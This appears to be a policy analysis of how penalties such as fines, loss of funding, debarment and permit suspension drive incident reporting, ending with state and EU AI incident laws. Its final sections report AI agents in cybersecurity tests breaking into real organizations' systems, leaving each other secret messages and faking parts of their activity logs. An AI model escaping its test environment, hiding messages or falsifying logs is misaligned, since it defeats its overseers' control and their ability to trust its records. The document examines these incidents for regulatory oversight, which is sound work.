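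The opposing view is that nobody believes a threat that would mainly hurt students. Pasachoff describes and rejects this objection and several others, including that grant offices exist to hand out money, have few staff to spare for enforcement, and face political resistance when they try to take money back. She quotes another law professor, Samuel Bagenstos, who called the threat of withholding federal funds "remote at best." If college leaders agree, the possible loss of aid gives them no more reason to report than the fine alone does.

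Liberty's behavior also fits this view. It broke the law for seven years with all that aid at risk, and the department settled for an amount smaller than one week of the aid.

Pasachoff replies that cutting off funds can leave the intended beneficiaries better off if it makes the recipient and others comply in future. That reply is weaker for student aid, because students who lose their aid this year may have to drop out, while most of those who benefit from more accurate crime figures will enroll later.

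If the threat of losing federal aid works, colleges that depend heavily on that aid should leave fewer crimes out of their statistics than similar colleges that depend on it less. Comparing the two groups would give better evidence than counting how often colleges lose aid, because both sides of the argument expect that to happen almost never. Auditors would have to check published figures against case files at randomly chosen colleges in both groups, since a low figure could mean either little crime or much concealment.

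Provisional certification offers another test, because the threat of losing aid should be more believable when the department does not have to hold a hearing first. If the threat matters, a college should report more completely when it moves from full to provisional certification, and less completely when it moves back. Researchers would have to allow for the closer supervision that may come with provisional status. Records of settlement talks could also help by showing whether the department's lawyers raised the loss of aid and whether the college gave up more when they did. The clearest evidence would be more complete reports from other colleges in the year after a college actually lost its aid.

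Yung's results support the skeptics on one point. The universities in that study could in theory have lost their aid throughout the period, but the figures they reported rose only during the audits, so the threat did not make them report fully in ordinary years. The threat may still help the department get a better settlement from a college it has already caught, but that is different from getting a college to report a crime that nobody else knows about.

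### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it intended to close the Department of Education and cut its workforce by about half. According to Putrim (2026), in *Modernizing Campus Accountability*, it is unclear whether the cuts reached the group that enforces the Clery Act. NACCOP, an association of campus compliance officers, reminded its members in *Is the Clery Act On Life Support?* that their colleges' federal aid still depended on obeying the act. That remains true, but if there are fewer reviewers, colleges have less reason to expect a visit.

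Senators Gillibrand and Grassley introduced a new version of the 2014 bill in 2025. The *Campus Accountability and Safety Act* would let the Secretary fine a college up to 1 percent of its operating budget for each year that it failed to meet certain new duties, such as appointing a specialist to whom students could report assaults anonymously. A university with a $2 billion budget could owe up to $20 million a year, more than Liberty's record fine. Like the loss of aid, the fine would grow with the size of the college, but it would not take aid away from students. It would not apply to missing crime statistics. The bill would also create a public website listing the department's pending Clery investigations and their outcomes.

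Another proposal, America First Legal's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Campus Crime Reporting Requirements* (2026), asks the department to require colleges to count crimes connected with protests, including trespass, vandalism and simple assault, and to publish a separate report on political and religious violence. Colleges could then fail to report more incidents because they would have more to disclose.

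## How have similar penalties worked in other reporting laws?

Like the Department of Education, other agencies have mostly left their harshest penalties unused. The best results came from a milder penalty. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, got nearly all its grantees to report clinical trial results after it began withholding the next year's funding until they did. NIH already knew which trials were overdue. Regulators don't have that advantage with cyber incidents and wouldn't have it with most AI incidents.

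### Clinical trial results

A company that tests a drug has good reason to publish a success and keep quiet about a failure. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 therefore requires those responsible for most drug and medical device trials beyond the earliest stage to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. They must generally post the results there within a year of completion.

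The act has two penalties much like the Clery Act's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). Researchers with federal grants can also lose their funding. NIH can suspend grants to a whole institution over a single trial covered by the act, according to *NIH Biomedical Research*, a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If a trial falls only under NIH's own, broader reporting policy, NIH can suspend only the award that funded it.

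The FDA has to send a formal notice and wait 30 days before it can fine anyone, and it usually sends a preliminary warning first. At $10,000 a day, a company that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.65 million. By April 2026, the agency had issued 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. None had led to a fine, Columbia Gorge News reported. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list still showed no fines in July. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

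NIH had never suspended a grant over missing trial results either, its officials told GAO, and no later suspension seems to have become public.

The FDA has done little even though violations are easy to detect. Because trials are registered near their start, anyone can look up which ones have passed their deadline without results. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or had not completed a quality review. According to FDA (2026), 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the site. The agency found far more apparent violations in this one search than it had sent warnings about in 13 years.

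The FDA has also declined to promise fines. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, an advocacy group, petitioned the agency to send more notices and impose penalties where appropriate. FDA (2024) granted the petition in part. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused the request on fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

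The warnings seem to work. More than 90 percent of researchers who received a preliminary warning responded quickly, and they took a median of three weeks to comply, according to BioSpace's *NIH Inspector General Half of Clinical Trials Fail to Meet Reporting Standards*. Some may have feared a fine, and others may have forgotten the deadline. Either way, the FDA could probably have collected many more results by sending more letters.

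### How NIH got its grantees to report

Earlier studies cited by GAO found that researchers who depend on NIH grants complied less often than drug companies, which face only the fines. If the threat of losing federal money makes organizations report, the researchers should have complied more often. A similar comparison, between colleges that depend more and less on federal money, would test the Clery Act's threat.

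Large drug companies do have other advantages. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, a former director of the FDA's drug center, says they have regulatory departments that keep track of such deadlines and generally report better than academic medical centers. But grantees also had little reason to take the threat seriously. A 2022 audit by the health department's inspector general found that NIH had taken limited enforcement action and kept funding new research by people who had not reported.

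NIH then made the loss of money automatic. Since October 2021, its grant system has rejected annual progress reports from grantees who are late in registering a trial or posting its results. Without the progress report, the grantee can't receive the next year's funding. In July 2022 NIH added a process in which it contacts late grantees directly, in two rounds, and may suspend them 60 days after the first notice. Officials told GAO that by November NIH had brought 235 late grantees into compliance, and that they didn't expect to have to suspend anyone.

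| Trials | Posted results | Posted on time |
|---|---|---|
| 72 NIH-funded trials due in 2019 or 2020, in the inspector general's audit | 65% | 49% |
| 530 NIH-funded trials due in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, in NIH's own analysis | 96% | 37% |
| All trials very likely covered by the 2007 act and past their deadline, in the FDA's 2026 analysis | 70% | Not given |

The figures for the 530 trials come from CenterWatch's *NIH Considers Increased Enforcement as Two-Thirds of Trials Miss Reporting Deadlines*. The increase from 65 to 96 percent probably overstates the effect of the new check, because the samples differ and some researchers in the later one may have had longer to catch up. NIH was also contacting people directly, which might have worked without any threat to their funding. Still, nearly complete but mostly late reporting is what one would expect if many researchers missed the deadline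 and then found they needed to post their results to get paid. Most of the deadlines in the later sample fell before NIH had both measures in place.

The new measures had not yet improved registration. About 17 percent of NIH-funded trial registrations in fiscal year 2022 were late, much the same as in the previous three years.

NIH has also tried a stronger version on its own scientists. Two of the 49 in-house trials with results due in 2022 had missed the deadline. Both lead researchers posted their results after NIH withheld approval for new research and began other disciplinary steps. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are among the few in which an agency withheld something a researcher wanted and then got the missing report.

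The automatic check is a more credible threat to a grantee than an institution-wide suspension, because no official has to decide to impose it and the harm is limited. The money becomes available again once the researcher posts the results. An AI law could use the same method for reports due on a schedule. For example, an agency could withhold a contract payment until the developer filed a quarterly statement listing its incidents or declaring that it had none.

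But the agency's computer could only check that a statement had arrived. AI incidents aren't registered before they happen, so the agency would have no earlier record to compare with the statement, and a developer that hid an incident could file a false one and still be paid. A defense contractor that hid a cyber incident could do much the same.

### Defense contractors and false certifications

A standard clause in defense contracts requires a company to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident compromises controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The company must also include the clause in its contracts with subcontractors that handle such information. The clause still applies, according to *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a July 2026 memo from the Department of War, formerly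 the Defense Department.

A contractor that hides a breach violates its contract, and an agency could suspend or debar it. There seems to be no public case of the department excluding a company for this. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate like the one for clinical trials, because no register lists the breaches that companies should have reported.

The government has done better against false statements about security. The False Claims Act lets it recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly cheats it out of money. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity or knowingly failed to report incidents.

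Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, agreed to pay $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity manager at the company, brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. Penn State, which had earlier paid a record Clery fine, settled a cybersecurity case for $1.25 million in 2024.

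MORSECORP, a smaller defense contractor, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million. In 2021 it had reported a security score of 104 to the government, close to the maximum of 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

Most of these cases involved companies that claimed protections they did not have, rather than companies that hid a breach. The settlements did not exclude anyone from federal contracts, although such settlements usually leave agencies free to do so separately. The cases therefore provide little evidence that the threat of exclusion makes contractors report incidents.

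Whistleblower rewards like those under the False Claims Act could raise the probability of detection. An engineer at an AI developer might know about an incident that stayed inside the company's network, and a share of several million dollars is a strong reason to tell the government. A larger fine or a longer exclusion from federal contracts does not give the engineer that reason. But the False Claims Act protects federal money, so it generally would not cover a developer with no federal business.

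The DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) proposal would tie incident reports more directly to federal payments. It would require contractors that supply information technology to report security incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within eight hours. Bidders would have to state that they had submitted all their incident reports completely and accurately. The proposal calls compliance "material to eligibility and payment." A false statement violates the False Claims Act only if it is material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. A contractor that hid an incident and then bid for work could therefore face triple damages as well as the loss of the contract.

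The proposal would also give CISA, the FBI and the contracting agency full access to the relevant systems and staff after an incident. This access could reveal what a short report had left out, but investigators would first need to know about the incident.

The proposal was not in force in November 2026. At that time, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

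Meanwhile, the Department of War has postponed outside checks on contractors' security. In a July 2026 memo, it suspended the phase of its certification program due to begin in November and told contracting officers to remove certain certification requirements from solicitations and contracts. Contractors can still assess themselves, as MORSECORP did, so the government now relies more on whistleblowers to expose false assessments.

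### The critical infrastructure law

In 2022 Congress passed a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It covers organizations in sectors such as energy, finance and health care, including those with no federal contracts. Once its rules take effect, these organizations will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

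CIRCIA has no fine for failing to report. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it first asks for the information. If the company does not answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can take the company to court for ignoring it. The law also rewards companies for reporting on time by giving their reports legal protections, including limits on how regulators can use them against the company. Information that CISA has to obtain by subpoena does not get these protections.

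CISA's April 2024 proposed rule would add an eligibility penalty by letting the agency refer companies to the federal officials who handle suspension and debarment. This is the closest existing parallel to using federal contracts to enforce AI incident reporting, because the duty to report would apply across whole industries and the contract penalty would reinforce it. It also has the same weakness, which is that some of the companies have no federal contracts to lose.

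CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It held town halls in June 2026 to hear more views on the proposal, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). CISA sent a final version to the White House on October 1, and Mascellino reported on November 10 that it was still under review. The text is not public, and it is unclear how much CISA has changed, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). The final rule may not include the debarment referral. More than four years after Congress passed the law, there is still no record of how companies respond to it.

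### The suspension of BP

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did exclude a supplier that the government needed, the British oil company BP. On November 28, 2012, it suspended BP and some of its affiliates from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity." Two weeks earlier, BP had agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, an oil rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico that killed 11 workers.

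Most of the charges concerned the deaths, but BP also admitted obstructing Congress by withholding documents and understating how fast oil was flowing from the well. The case shows how exclusion affects a very large company and its customer, but it can't show whether exclusion deters concealment, because the EPA was responding to the whole disaster.

BP was one of the US military's main fuel suppliers, with contracts worth more than $1 billion a year. But its annual revenue was over $370 billion, so the contracts were well under 1 percent of its business. If the suspension had cost BP $1.3 billion in sales a year, at a 5 percent profit margin, the company would have lost about $84 million in profit over the full fifteen and a half months, far less than the roughly $4 billion it had agreed to pay in the criminal case.

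The actual loss of fuel business was probably smaller, because the suspension did not cancel existing contracts. An agency head who found a compelling reason could also waive the suspension to allow a new contract with BP, so the military did not have to go without fuel it couldn't buy elsewhere.

BP nevertheless sued the EPA over the suspension in August 2013, and the British government supported it in court. Federal oil leases may have mattered more to BP than fuel sales. The suspension kept the company from acquiring new leases in the Gulf, one of its most important production areas, and no one else could grant leases in those waters. Federal compute could give the government similar leverage over an AI developer.

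The EPA lifted the suspension in March 2014, and BP dropped its lawsuit. Under a five-year agreement, BP had to meet requirements on safety, ethics and corporate governance, and pay for an EPA-approved independent auditor to review its compliance every year. Six days after the suspension ended, BP was the highest bidder for about two dozen tracts in a Gulf lease sale.

The auditor is the part of the agreement most relevant to incident reporting. An agency that uses a suspension to place an auditor inside a company may learn about incidents the company would not have reported, as seems to have happened during the Clery audits. The EPA obtained those terms from BP even though the company had little fuel revenue at stake, but the leases gave the agency additional leverage.

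### Are some companies too big to debar?

Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner argue in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011) that the government rarely excludes its largest suppliers for foreign bribery because it can't manage without them. They say a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but losing government contracts would be a serious deterrent if officials were willing to impose that penalty. For example, the German engineering company Siemens paid US authorities $800 million in 2008 to resolve bribery charges and remained eligible for federal contracts.

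Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, replied in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that the legal purpose of debarment is to protect the government from untrustworthy suppliers, not to punish them for past conduct. A company that has removed those responsible and improved its controls may no longer pose a risk. On this view, large companies often avoid debarment because they can afford to reform quickly.

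Boeing's suspension fits both accounts. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space units because the company had obtained a competitor's documents while competing for rocket launch contracts. The suspension lasted 20 months, so Boeing's size did not make it immune. But the Air Force granted waivers for some launches it considered essential.

If Tillipman is right about the law, an AI developer that hid an incident could expect to regain its eligibility once it had replaced the managers responsible and improved its reporting. If the critics are right, the developers with the best models would have the least to fear, because agencies would find them hardest to replace. Either way, a developer deciding whether to hide its first incident would expect to lose much less than if the penalty were the permanent loss of every contract.

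### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, needed California's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars there. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, but that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government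 agency.

Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other senior staff and laid off about a quarter of its employees.

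The fines came later and were much smaller.

| Authority | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Justice Department | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

The fines against Cruise totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year, so the fines amounted to less than one day of those savings. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides in California by then.

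The permit suspension was only one cause of the closure. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the service. The DMV also suspended the permits partly over the danger of the cars themselves, and it might have acted even if Cruise had described the whole crash immediately. But losing the permits clearly hurt the company far more than the fines did.

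Even so, Cruise's staff did not tell the DMV about the dragging when they met, although the company's whole California business was at risk. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and a hostile attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that employees had intended to deceive officials. If that is right, a harsher penalty might have made little difference, because nobody had calmly weighed the risks of silence. Cruise later admitted in the criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

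The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits quickly because it was not a customer and lost no service. Cruise also could not replace the permits, whereas a developer that lost a federal contract could find another buyer. The case is therefore better evidence for the power of a license than of a contract.

The table compares how much each group depended on what the government could take away, whether officials took it, and what followed.

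| Case | Dependence | Use of the sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grantees | High | No known suspension of grants; automatic hold on the next year's money since 2021 | 96% of trials in NIH's analysis had results, mostly late |
| Trial sponsors without grants | None; they face only fines | No fines by July 2026 | About 30% of all covered trials, with or without grants, lacked results |
| Defense contractors | Often high | No known exclusion for hiding a cyber incident; several settlements over false security claims | Compliance rate unknown |
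| Companies covered by CIRCIA | Varies widely | Rule not yet in force | No record yet |
| BP | Under 1% of revenue, plus access to Gulf leases | Suspended for fifteen and a half months, with waivers possible | Five years of outside audits; effect on reporting unknown |
| Cruise | Total for driverless service in California | Permits suspended 22 days after the crash | Driverless service stopped and never resumed in California |

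## What must AI developers report, and what does silence cost?

Three US states have laws that require AI developers to report just a few kinds of serious incident. Only California's is in force, and a developer that hides such an incident there risks a fine of at most $1 million. European Union law covers somewhat more and allows much larger fines. None of these laws makes reporting a condition of federal contracts.

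The narrow definitions may matter more than the size of the fines. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies disclosed the break-ins publicly, but a California official said OpenAI's case fell below the state's reporting threshold.

### The laws in outline

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of a reportable incident. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its terms are in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois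 laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The state laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
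| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What counts | Four types of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | "Serious incidents" |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets specific deadlines |
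| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public? | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

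If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An ordinary report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description. The state's form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The states will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. This removes some of the bad publicity that discourages honest reporting, but also a check that the Clery Act provides. A student who reported an assault can read her college's annual security report and see whether the count looks too low. Someone who knows about an AI incident cannot see whether the developer reported it, although all three states let members of the public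 report incidents.

In the EU, the duty comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. A different provision, Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the European Commission (2025) treats the two duties separately. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

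- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives them five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report an incident that seriously harmed people's health, their rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says the Commission published the template in November 2025 and based it on the code's ninth commitment. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

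### What counts as an incident in the states

A developer must report an event to the states if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
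- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

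These thresholds are high. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to California. While amending the bill, the California Legislature limited some incident types to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Arnold and Llerena argue that under a law limited to mass harm, the government would mostly receive reports of events it would hear about anyway. Only the fourth description requires no injury or damage, and a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether an event fits it. They would prefer to base the reporting requirement on how much the government could learn from an event, such as a security failure or a model unexpectedly showing a dangerous capability. They think the states could ask for many more reports with little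 extra work because the reports are so short.

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local (2026) that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That argument is fair for routine breaches, because reports of them would bury the serious ones, but it is less persuasive for the theft of a frontier model or an agent's escape from its developer's control.

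### What a developer risks by staying silent

California, New York and Illinois can fine only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a large enough model must still report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

From January 2027, a large AI developer that hid an incident from all three states could owe up to $3 million. Hiding a second incident could add up to $7 million more, because New York and Illinois triple their maximum fine after a first violation. In each state, the attorney general has to sue to collect the fine, whereas the Department of Education can fine a college through its own proceedings.

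The state laws penalize a failure to report "an incident," so each hidden incident probably counts as one violation, however long the developer stays silent. The two bills before Congress would count each day as a separate violation. Hiding an incident for 30 days beyond the deadline could cost $60 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act, or $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's worldwide turnover, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would hurt most developers far more than losing a single government customer.

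New York and Illinois bar large AI developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a license, but neither law lets officials withdraw permission to operate because a developer hid an incident, a power California's motor vehicle department had over Cruise.

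The states have a few ways to find out what a developer has not reported. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they tell the authorities about violations, but New York's act has no comparable section. None of the three gives whistleblowers a share of the penalty, which they can receive under the False Claims Act.

Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. Neither of the other states has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to incidents. They don't have to check the incident reports, because those fall under a different section of the act. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could find an incident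 that the developer hadn't reported. The audits may do more for honest reporting than the fines will, given how much more universities reported during Clery audits.

Large AI developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. As with overdue clinical trial results, officials can see when a scheduled summary has not arrived. The summaries can also cover dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August 2026, OpenAI had said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and had paused some internal work on it. Nothing had happened that would count as an incident, but an assessment of the model's internal use would belong in a summary. But a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize.

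### The federal contract clause

The AI contract clause that GSA proposed in March, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before a formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or AI agent, in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses only for internal work. A contractor must notify the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The deadline in the March draft covered any confirmed or suspected security incident, and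 the contractor would also have had to notify CISA, according to Holland & Knight.

The contractor has seven days to disclose a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its answers less truthful or increases their bias. This requirement is the clause's closest equivalent to a safety report, but it covers changes to the product the government is buying.

The government can suspend use of the model at any time, and after a breach it can end the contract for cause. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem, but GSA removed that limit. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor may also have to pay for removing the system, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause, according to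 Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Two examples show how little this duty overlaps with the state laws. Suppose a contractor gives a technical support company more access to an agency's data than the work requires. Nobody is hurt and no model misbehaves, so the state laws require no report, but the contractor may have to notify the agency. Now suppose one of the contractor's unreleased models escapes a test and attacks a hospital's computers. If patients are injured, the states should receive a report. The GSA clause would not require one, because the model was not part of the product and touched no government data.

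The clause also has a limited flow-down, because a contractor must pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose model reaches an agency through a cloud company might never see that data, so the clause might not bind it. During the comment period, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That approach is sensible for protecting data but works badly for safety incidents, because the company that trained the model is often the only one that knows what happened in its tests.

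### Agents that left their test environments

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had entered real systems at three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed similar incidents, and outside testers soon found more examples involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents took over a German website.

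Under SB 53, the Hugging Face incident could only have fit the fourth description, since it caused no known injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage. To fit, it had to meet all three of that description's conditions.

For the incident to qualify, the model must have deceived its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

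The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met this condition because OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive.

They consider the condition of materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the actual harm fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A regulator could reply that the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, two of the behaviors in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of very large-scale harm, and one successful break-in is not enough to establish that risk.

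Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, and it is unclear whether the office has reconsidered. The timing supports Arnold and Llerena's objection that officials need the facts from a report to decide whether the law requires one.

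Anthropic's incidents seem even less likely to qualify. Anthropic says the test environment was already connected to the internet by mistake, so there is less reason to think its models deceived anyone to get out. The answers would probably be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws, which use the same definition as California's, but those laws were not yet in force.

EU law might have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. A released model also took part, which weakens the argument that Article 55 didn't apply. It is also unclear whether an intrusion that causes no measurable harm counts as a serious incident. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed an EU report about the German website, but nobody has said which obligation it filed under. The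 GSA clause had not taken effect when these incidents happened, and none of them is known to have involved government data.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosures, in which companies chose what to reveal. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Even so, their report contains far more than the short statement that SB 53 would have required.

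Anthropic found its incidents because it went looking for them after a competitor's disclosure. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report. A larger penalty for failing to report gives it no reason to search, and might discourage it from looking closely.

### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public record of a fine for hiding an AI incident under any of these laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident. Members of Congress have demanded records from the company, with little success. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

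The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, its first regulatory move under the AI Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so here too the regulator acted after the companies' problems had become public.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its leaders had opposed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

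### No link to federal contracts

None of these state or EU laws makes a developer that breaks them ineligible for federal contracts. The two federal bills rely on fines. The GSA clause puts a federal contract at risk, but only for breaches of that contract's terms. The 2023 proposal on contractors' cyber incidents would tie reporting to eligibility and payment, but it was written for information security and is not yet in force.

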